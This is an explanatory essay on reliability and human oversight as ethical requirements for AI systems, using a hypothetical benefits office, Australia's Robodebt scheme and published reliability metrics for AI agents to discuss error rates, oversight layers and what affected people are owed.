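# Reliability and human oversight as ethical requirements for AI systems in use

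## What reliability and human oversight mean

Reliability and human oversight are two of the main requirements that ethics guidelines set for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should under real conditions, including how predictably and how severely it fails. Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Engineers and psychologists studied both in factories, power stations and aircraft long before AI ethics codes included them. They matter ethically because AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job, a diagnosis or a welfare payment. When such a system fails, a person can lose something important, and the loss can be permanent if nobody is in a position to notice the failure and correct it.

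In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a month. The system gets about 2% of them wrong, and the office's staff can overrule it. The company that developed the system and supplied it to the city is the provider. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A caseworker whom the city has assigned to monitor the decisions, and who can change them, is an overseer. The claimant and the claimant's children are affected persons, meaning people whose lives the system's outputs change, whether or not they ever use it.

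An overseer depends on both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. At a 2025 seminar recorded by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described how the EU's AI Act divides the work between them. The provider decides which oversight measures to build into the system and which to leave to the deployer. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. In the benefits office, a caseworker will reverse a refusal only if the provider's software allows it and the city leaves time to read the file.

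### Reliability and average accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the usual engineering definition of reliability in its guidance on AI risk. Under this definition, which comes from an international technical standard, an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. A system can perform "as required" only if someone has decided what it must do. Because the conditions must also be stated, a system can be called reliable only for a particular use in a particular setting, not in general.

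Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, measures only a small part of reliability. Suppose two systems read scanned forms, and each is right 95% of the time. The first reads every printed form correctly and misreads every handwritten one, and one form in twenty is handwritten. The second also misreads one form in twenty, but with no pattern that anyone can find. An office using the first system can give the handwritten forms to a clerk and let the system read the rest. With the second system, a clerk would have to reread every form to find the same number of errors, so the system would save no work.

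The first system's 95% accuracy also depends partly on the post it receives. If the same software moves to an office where half the forms are handwritten, it will be right only half the time. A predictable failure is an advantage only if someone acts on the prediction. If the office never learns about the handwriting problem, or ignores it, the errors will keep falling on the same people, whereas the second system spreads its errors over everybody.

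Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with tools as well as giving answers. Accuracy, they argue, cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control handle reliability, and drew out four dimensions, each with its own measurements:

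- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when someone runs the same task again.
- Robustness is whether it holds up when conditions shift, for instance when a customer writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence tells users when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in the narrow sense that they give the word, is how bad the consequences are when it does fail. An accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as one failure each.

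In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a newer, more accurate model is also more dependable.

Rabanser and colleagues go further and would rather have a system whose failures people can anticipate than one whose failures are rare but come without warning. That seems too strong as a general rule. A system that makes one mild, unforeseeable mistake in a million cases is surely better than one that fails on a fifth of them, even if we know which fifth. The rule is most convincing where failures are severe and someone is ready to step in when a case of the predicted kind occurs.

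### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, spotting a mistake by chance does not count, and an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Interventions can range from correcting one output to redesigning the system.

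Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. By that test, a caseworker who signs every decision without reading it provides no effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, they catch wrong outputs while the system is running. At the highest, people and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires overseers to leave good outputs unchanged as well as correct bad ones.

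The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, defines oversight more narrowly. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight means that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS discusses only real-time oversight, because that is when someone can still stop an output before it takes effect. It also warns that adding a human to a process does not in itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

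For a single claimant, oversight needs to happen in real time, since a correction made before the refusal letter goes out prevents the harm altogether. But some faults can't be seen in a single case as it happens, so Gaube and colleagues separate the task from its oversight and divide the oversight into at least three layers. In one of their examples, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The task layer contains the software, the doctors who act on its marks and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time.

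Real-time oversight means checking single outputs, with the power to change or stop them before they do harm. In the benefits office, a caseworker reads a refusal, sees that the system has counted a one-off payment as monthly income, and overrules it. Systemic oversight means checking how the system performs across many cases, then changing the system, the task or the organisation. An analyst for the city might go through six months of decisions, find that refusals have doubled among claimants with two part-time jobs, and ask the provider to retrain the system. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer compares the decisions with benefits law and the supply contract, and can insist on a correction even if the provider or the analyst would prefer to postpone it.

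A caseworker could not have seen the doubling in a single file, and each refusal may have looked defensible. The analyst finds the pattern only after some claimants have gone without money. People in each layer therefore depend on the others for information, and a caseworker who keeps correcting the same error needs a way to report it to someone who can fix the cause. The layers are roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who uses diagnostic software, overrides it and reports its mistakes works in both the task layer and the real-time oversight layer.

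An older vocabulary, used in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), classifies oversight by the person's role in the decision: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary from the law firm In Principle, distinguishes the three by how much the person has to do. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without a person's active involvement, so a refusal of benefits, for example, is a conscious human decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human in command, people control whether and how the system is used. The commentary interprets this last approach as reviewing overall results. In its example of a system that sets pay rises, the overseer does not examine individual rises and checks only that the whole set meets a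 defined level of parity. Human-in-command is broader than that interpretation, since it includes the power to switch the system off permanently.

The benefits office could hold back every decision until a caseworker approves it, let decisions go out while caseworkers watch and reverse the ones that look wrong, or have managers study the monthly totals. It could also have a person review a decision whenever a claimant objects, which Lauber-Rönsberg counts as a further form of human involvement. The older terms suggest choosing one position, but the three layers can operate together and usually need to, since an office with a human in the loop on every claim may still have nobody who looks at the totals.

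Putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the person influences the decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. If officers accept a score mainly because a machine produced it, the process is close to full automation, even though a human formally makes the decision.

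### How both became ethical requirements

People worried that humans were poor monitors of machines long before the current systems existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet still leave them the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators are left with two kinds of task, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

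Automation undermines the ability to do either. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may now be inexperienced at running it. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing what happens. Operators take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators must also judge whether the automatic system is doing the job properly, even though the plant installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge wrote that automation leaves the operator a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who still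 runs the process by hand.

Better reliability can make oversight harder. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. The two goals can also conflict in design. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a strength when a system under stress degrades gracefully, losing performance bit by bit. Bainbridge advised against this because a gradual decline is hard for the people monitoring a system to notice, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. To meet both demands, a system must keep working under stress and also clearly alert its overseers that it is under stress.

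Unlike operators in a reactor control room, caseworkers in a benefits office don't have to act within seconds. They can also examine a file at leisure, which Bainbridge's operators could not do with a running process. But the problems of fading skill and the dullness of looking for rare errors still apply. Bainbridge wrote mainly about keeping plants running safely, but she also thought it unjust to give operators a job that is "very boring but very responsible" and no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands.

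Thirty-six years later, both ideas appeared in ethics guidelines from a High-Level Expert Group set up by the European Commission. The group presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft in a public consultation. They contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Reliability falls under the second, which says that systems should be accurate, reliable and reproducible and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

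The two requirements have different moral grounds. Robustness is meant to prevent harm, including unintended harm. *In Principle* traces oversight to respect for human autonomy, the principle that people should keep the leading role in shaping their world even where a machine outperforms them. If oversight were justified only by preventing harm, a sufficiently reliable system would no longer need it, but the autonomy argument requires oversight however reliable the system is.

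UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also addressed these themes in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed it as the first truly global framework on AI. States apply it voluntarily. It calls for public oversight as well as oversight by individuals, and asks states to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity can always be held responsible for any stage of a system's life. People may choose to hand over control in limited contexts because a system works well, but that choice has to remain theirs. The Recommendation calls for a human to make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. A refused benefits claim may belong in that class, because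 even if the city pays the arrears a few months later, it may not be able to give the claimant back the flat they lost in the meantime.

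## Deciding what is owed to the people a system affects

A caseworker who studies a file carefully and still misjudges the claim harms the claimant but does not obviously wrong them. Any office that handles thousands of claims will make mistakes. Whether a mistake is also a moral wrong depends on how it came about, especially who chose to run the risk, who could have reduced it and who gained from it. The ethical case for reliability rests on these questions. The case for human oversight is separate, and part of it would hold even if the system never made a mistake.

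### Why an unreliable system can wrong people

For the benefits office, the argument has five premises:

1. By using the system, the city exposes claimants to a risk of serious loss, because some of the decisions will be wrong.
2. Nobody may impose a risk of serious loss on other people without a justification that takes those people's interests into account.
3. The claimants did not accept the risk and had no realistic way to avoid it.
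4. The city or the provider could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.
5. The city takes much of the benefit, in staff time saved, while the claimants carry the worst of the errors and get nothing for carrying them.

If all five hold, the city cannot adequately justify running the system in its present state, and it wrongs the claimants by doing so, even if its intentions are good.

Raji and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to look for "ethical" ways to deploy a system before anyone has established that it works or brings any benefit. One of their cases is MiDAS, software that led the US state of Michigan to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. People debating whether MiDAS treated different groups equally would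 have missed that most of its automated accusations were false. AI models have become far more capable since 2022, so it may no longer be true that deployed systems often fail, but even a very capable model will fail at a task if the data it receives does not contain the answer.

The claim that imposing a risk needs a justification comes from the philosophy of risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough saving for taxpayers can outweigh any loss to a single claimant. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to be put at risk of harm by others. An absolute right of this kind would forbid driving, since every driver endangers others. Hansson therefore allowed exposing a person to a risk if this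 is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and each gets to drive in return. Claimants bear a risk from the city without imposing one on it, although they may gain from faster decisions. Whether the arrangement works to their advantage depends on how often it fails them and how the city treats them when it does.

Claimants' consent does very little to justify the risk of error, even if a city argues that they accepted it when they signed the application form. The alternative to signing was to go without an income, and few of them could have known the error rate.

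The argument depends largely on whether the city could have reduced the risk. If a week of testing would have shown that the system misreads the income of people with two part-time jobs, the city has no good answer to a claimant it refused for that reason. A risk that no affordable measure could lower is easier to defend, but it isn't automatically acceptable, because the city can choose not to use the system or to use it only for approvals.

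In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson added a way to examine who gains from a risk. They distinguish the people exposed to the risk, the people who decide on it and the people who benefit from it, and ask how far these groups overlap. A mountaineer belongs to all three. In the benefits office, the city decides and benefits, while the claimants are exposed. This separation doesn't prove that the claimants are wronged, but it means the city has little reason of its own to be careful.

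Using an unreliable system may wrong even the claimants whose cases it decides correctly. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argued in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk can wrong people even if it never turns into harm. A trap on a woodland path takes away a safe route, even from a walker who happens to go another way, and a person with fewer safe options has less control over their own life. One objection is that a walker who never learns of the trap loses nothing they would miss. Oberdiek's argument seems stronger for claimants, who have only one way to get the benefit. Whether the risk alone wrongs them makes little practical difference, because nobody can tell beforehand which claimants will be harmed, so the same precautions have to protect all of them.

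### Why people may be owed oversight

The most common argument for human oversight is the instrumental one that overseers prevent harm by catching errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of border police who use AI to analyse airline passenger records. The system produces only probabilities, so an officer reviews its analysis before deciding whether to investigate a traveller. The argument depends on whether overseers do catch errors, and an officer who trusts the system too much, has too little time or knows too little to challenge it will catch few. Corrêa and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act relies on this argument. The Act states that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not name human autonomy as a purpose, although many scholars and the European Commission's 2019 guidelines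 do.

Other arguments would apply even to an accurate system. If the system refuses a claim, and the refusal is correct given everything in the file, the claimant may still be owed three things.

One thing owed to people affected by a decision is the reasons for it. Without reasons, they can't assess the decision. A claimant whose letter says only "refused" can't tell whether the office made a mistake, or whether a new claim would succeed after a change of job.

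People affected by a system are also owed a hearing, a chance to give their side before the decision becomes final. A claimant may know that a large deposit was a loan from a sister, and the system can interpret every document it has correctly and still lack that fact. Many people would want a hearing even if it didn't change the decision, because an authority that decides without listening to them treats their account as worthless.

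The most demanding thing that affected people might be owed is a decision by a human being. Corrêa and colleagues give two grounds for it. The first is that people, unlike AI systems, can answer for a decision and make amends. The second is that people can respond to circumstances with empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and learns that the student has an undiagnosed learning disability or cares for younger siblings. The teacher then extends deadlines or changes the form of assessment, where a fixed standard would have penalised the student again. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), offered another ground: in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. Software that decides claims does not meet this condition because, unlike a caseworker, it could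 not one day be a claimant.

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined arguments of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found none of them strong enough to support a general right. Much of what people dislike about machine decisions is also true of human ones. A caseworker's reasoning is opaque too, and the reasons written in the file may not be the real ones. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", using "calibrated" broadly to describe a system designed to respect due process, privacy and equality.

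Huq's criticism most weakens the demand for a human decision. A machine can in principle state which rule and which income figure led to a refusal, and can take new evidence and decide again. Even accountability doesn't require a human in every case, since a named official can answer for the system as a whole. The role-reversal argument is harder for Huq to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how well anyone decides. But it concerns the proper relation between citizens, and people who find that relation unimportant in a routine benefits decision have no reason to accept its conclusion.

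### When the machine is more accurate than its overseers

According to *In Principle*, critics of AI regulation regularly object that people cannot properly oversee a machine whose abilities exceed their own. The strongest version of the objection is that human checks make the results worse, so the office harms some claimants for the sake of a safeguard.

For example, with its 2% error rate, the system makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 claims a month. Caseworkers deciding alone might get 5% wrong, which would be 500 mistakes. If the city asks the caseworkers to check every decision the system makes, and their detection rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that they catch) is 50%, they remove 100 mistakes. But they also make wrongful overrides, changing correct outputs to wrong ones. If they do this to 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 196 mistakes. The total is then 296, which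 is fewer than the caseworkers would make alone but 48% more than the system would.

The general condition is short. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the share of correct outputs that overseers wrongly override. Checking every output reduces the number of errors only if

*d* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

If the system errs in 2% of cases and caseworkers catch half of those errors, they must wrongly override no more than about 1% of correct decisions to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If the provider cuts the error rate to 0.2% and caseworkers still catch half the errors, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Overseers therefore have to be more careful as the system improves. The EDPS cites a related warning from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with slow and biased human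 judgement undermining the machine's speed and consistency. How often real overseers catch or introduce errors has to be measured by experiment.

Where overseers fail that condition, the instrumental argument no longer supports having a person check every output merely to reduce the number of errors. It can still support narrower checks, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the system approves 8,000 of the 10,000 claims and refuses 2,000, and its 200 mistakes are 100 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments. The city asks caseworkers to read only the refusals and lets them change any to approvals. They catch half of the wrongful refusals, which leaves 50. They also wrongly override 3% of the 1,900 correct refusals, which adds 57 wrongful payments, for a total of 157. The office now makes 207 mistakes instead of 200. The city has still improved matters if being wrongly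 refused money for rent is much worse than a mistaken payment is for the public.

The instrumental argument for systemic oversight is stronger. The objection assumes that the system is more accurate than people, and the city can know this only if someone keeps comparing the system's decisions with the right answers, because a system that was more accurate last year may not be now.

Claimants are still owed reasons, because explaining a decision neither changes it nor adds errors. They are also still owed a hearing, because assessing a file accurately doesn't help them if the file is incomplete. Neither requires a human to make the decision, though a person may be better at drawing out a confused or frightened claimant's story.

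Requiring a human decision in every case fails as a general rule. If the office replaced a system that errs in 2% of cases with caseworkers who err in 5%, 300 more people a month would get a wrong decision, and many of them would have preferred the machine. It is more defensible to let claimants ask for a person to decide, because those who ask have accepted the extra risk rather than had it imposed on them. But confident people will ask more often than those who are ill, ashamed or unable to follow the letter, so the city needs to make asking very easy. The argument from autonomy, which does not depend on accuracy, supports giving humans the power to change or stop the system, which they can do without reviewing each of its decisions.

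### Robodebt

Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpayments from people who had declared too little income while receiving benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which traces the scheme's failure to a calculation.

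Australian law based a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight. The government's software instead took the total that an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a worker earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and claimed benefit for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The tax office's record would show only the total of A$13,000. The software would have spread this over 26 fortnights, attributing A$500 to each, including the 13 in which the worker earned nothing. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software would have calculated an overpayment of A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights, and so a debt of A$2,600, although the worker owed nothing.

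Income averaging could work only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who wrote a report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students fared especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A more powerful program could not have solved the problem, because an annual total does not contain the fortnightly amounts and someone had to find them.

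Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and welfare records only as a reason to look into a case. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. It treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. The Commission called this burden unreasonable. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to recipients, to push them online.

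The department treated people who did not respond as having failed to disprove the debt. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials had good evidence that most people would not answer. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 anyway and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process. It could add a 10% penalty, and it could send debt collectors to people who had never seen a letter. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. Recipients therefore got neither reasons nor a real hearing, and nobody at the department had to judge whether the debt existed.

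Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet left averaging out and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Later, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside some debts because averages could not prove them. The department corrected those individual cases but refused to act on the systemic fault they revealed, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts on the available information, and ministers used that report to deflect critics.

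The Commission concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the press was already reporting false debts and a young man's suicide. The government kept raising debts on averages alone until November 2019, and stopped after the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not support them.

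All five premises of the argument about risk apply here. Recipients faced a risk of false debts that they had not accepted, and the department could have reduced it by going back to its old method of checking. The government expected to gain, since it had forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, of which Robodebt was the largest. In the end, public money was lost as well. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. The Commission puts the refunds slightly lower, at A$746 million.

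Compensation has followed slowly, in addition to the refunds. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government distributed about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement. Documents the Commission uncovered then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million for registered claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts their number at about 125,000 and the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

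Under the terms Beach approved, a person who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without evidence. Someone who was wrongly pursued but never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. People with greater losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. As of October 2026, the lawyers administering the scheme expected to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start the individual ones in mid-2028, more than a decade after the first false debts. This delay is a reason to doubt that a deployer can excuse a high error rate by promising to compensate people afterwards.

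Robodebt was rule-based software, not AI. It learned nothing from data and followed a fixed instruction to divide one number by another. The ethical analysis still applies to AI because neither the five premises nor the claims to reasons and a hearing depend on how a system arrives at its output. The EDPS likewise counts both AI and systems built on predefined rules as automated decision-making. The difference does affect how faults can be found. Government lawyers could read Robodebt's rule and see what was wrong with it before anyone ran it. A model trained on past decisions could make the same mistake without containing any line that states it, so the deployer would have to find the fault by testing. Robodebt does not answer the objection from superior accuracy, since the debts it produced were inaccurate.

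The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems. These recommendations differ slightly from the lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the Commission's message, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*: "There should have been a human in the loop". The Commission did not ask for a human to make every decision. Its recommendations match quite closely the claims that still hold after the objection from accuracy.

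### A procedure for setting an acceptable error rate

A deployer can use these arguments to set a reliability target by answering five questions before it puts a system to use. Who will the system affect? What kinds of error can it make? Who would each kind harm? Can anyone reverse the error, and how soon? What error rate could the deployer justify to the people harmed?

In the benefits office, the affected people include claimants, their children, landlords waiting for rent, and residents who pay for the benefits and use the city's other services. The two main kinds of error affect these groups very differently.

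| | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful payment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency without review | 100 of 8,000 eligible claimants a month (1.25%) | 100 of 2,000 ineligible claimants a month (5%) |
| Who bears it | The claimant and the claimant's family | Taxpayers and users of other services; also the claimant, if the city later reclaims the money |
| Who is likely to notice | The claimant, if the letter gives reasons | Often nobody, until an audit |
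| Reversal | The city can pay arrears, but may be unable to undo an eviction | The city can write the money off, or reclaim it from someone who may have spent it in good faith |

Of the 2,000 refusals, 100 are wrong, or one in 20. A claimant holding a refusal letter would be more interested in that figure than in the overall error rate of 2%, which is not in the table.

Whether the city could justify a rate depends on what it could do instead. If caseworkers read only the refusals and each file takes 20 minutes, reviewing 2,000 files takes about 667 hours a month, which costs €20,000 at €30 an hour. If a mistaken payment averages €500, the 57 extra ones cost another €28,500. The review prevents 50 wrongful refusals, at a cost of €970 each. Without it, the city would have to tell a family that had lost its home that €970 was too much to spend on preventing that, which is very hard to justify.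 The same answer would be reasonable if the refused claim was for a single payment of €50, so the city might review only refusals that threaten someone's rent or food.

Deciding what people are owed is partly a cost-benefit calculation, but under Oberdiek's contractualist approach, the test is whether one could justify a risk to each person who bears it, not whether total benefits exceed total costs. Saving many taxpayers a few cents each therefore doesn't outweigh one family's loss of its home. But money spent on reviews could have helped other people with strong claims, so the city has to compare the family's claim with each of theirs, and reasonable officials may disagree about the result.

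Averages can also hide the people with the best grounds for complaint. Suppose all 100 wrongful refusals fall on 500 eligible claimants who have two part-time jobs. Their risk is 20%, and the 1.25% risk for claimants in general does not justify it. The limit therefore has to hold for every group the city can identify, as well as overall.

With the review in place, the system and its overseers together would wrongly refuse 50 of 8,000 eligible claimants, or about one in 160. The city might accept that as its upper limit if it decides appeals within days and keeps paying rent support in the meantime. Continuing the payments would make more of the remaining errors reversible, which may help claimants more than a slightly lower error rate. The city could tolerate a much higher rate of wrongful payments, 157 of 2,000 ineligible claimants, because the public can absorb these losses. It should then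 reclaim money only from people who misled it, because billing others years later would move the loss from the public to people who had relied on the payments, as happened with some of the genuine overpayments under Robodebt.

Officials shouldn't answer the last question by themselves. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting welfare advocacy bodies before any project that changes the social security system, and recording which vulnerable people a compliance programme may affect and how staff will deal with them. Claimants know things the table leaves out, such as how quickly a landlord acts on a missed payment. The city also needs to write down its limits before it sees any test results. Once it has paid for the software, it will be under pressure to accept whatever error rate the software turns out to have.

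## Testing reliability before a system is used

Once a city has written down the error rates it could justify, it has to find out whether a system meets them. The provider will usually have test results, but the cases it tested may be quite unlike the city's claims. The city needs to choose what to measure and how many cases to test, and to take those cases from its own work.

### Putting numbers on reliability

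Rabanser and colleagues measure their four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) with scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They designed the scores for AI agents, but most suit any system that can repeat a task.

To measure outcome consistency, a tester gives the system the same task several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is

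(2*p* − 1)²

and the system's score is the average over all the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a result that can only be a success or a failure. That variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the system succeeds half the time. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score.

If a system succeeds in four of five runs, *p* is 0.8 and the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Five successes or five failures in five runs would score 1. A benefits system that refused the same eligible claimant every time would be perfectly consistent, so a high score is desirable only if the system is also accurate. Low consistency is itself a problem because chance decides some cases. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an airline's agent approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, so two customers with identical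 claims can get different answers.

Five runs per task is not many. Five random results sometimes agree by luck, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over a long list of tasks, when ideally it should score 0.

Robustness is simpler to measure. The tester measures accuracy under normal conditions, changes something that shouldn't matter, measures accuracy again and divides the second figure by the first. If a system decides 90% of claims correctly, but 81% after the office moves the income box to another page of the form, its robustness to that change is 0.9.

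Predictability depends on the confidence that a system attaches to each output. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the system is right. To measure it, the tester sorts the outputs into groups by stated confidence. In each group, *n* is the number of outputs, *c* is their average confidence and *a* is the share that are right, while *N* is the number of outputs in all the groups together. The calibration error is the sum, over all the groups, of

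(*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

where the bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this error from 1 to get their score.

Suppose the benefits office tests a system on 1,500 past claims and finds 30 mistakes. The system assigned 99% confidence to 1,200 of its decisions and got 12 wrong, so it was right 99% of the time and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It assigned 90% confidence to the other 300 and got 18 wrong, so it was right 94% of the time and the gap is 0.04. That group is a fifth of the cases, so the calibration error is 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008. If the office had caseworkers read only those 300 files, they would see 60% of the mistakes by reading 20% of the claims.

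A system that stated 98% confidence in each of the 1,500 decisions would have a calibration error of zero, but the office could not use those confidence scores to choose which files to read. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a system gives more confidence to a correct output than to an incorrect one.

The safety score needs a list of rules that the system must not break, such as never changing a booking without the customer's agreement. If *v* is the share of tasks in which the system breaks a rule, and *s* is the average severity in those tasks, the score is

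1 − *v* × *s*

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Multiplying frequency by severity is a standard way to express risk, but it can give very different systems the same score. A system that breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 tasks, always in a minor way, scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.9875. A system that breaks a rule in 20 tasks, ten times in a minor way and ten times seriously, has an average severity of 0.625 and also scores 0.9875. Most deployers would care about the difference between ten serious violations and none, so they should look at frequency (*v*) and average severity (*s*) separately, and at each serious case individually. Rabanser and colleagues publish both parts. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other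 1%.

### What tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Agents looked better calibrated on the cleaned set, because a confident, correct agent seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

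Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules, and it may have made mistakes.

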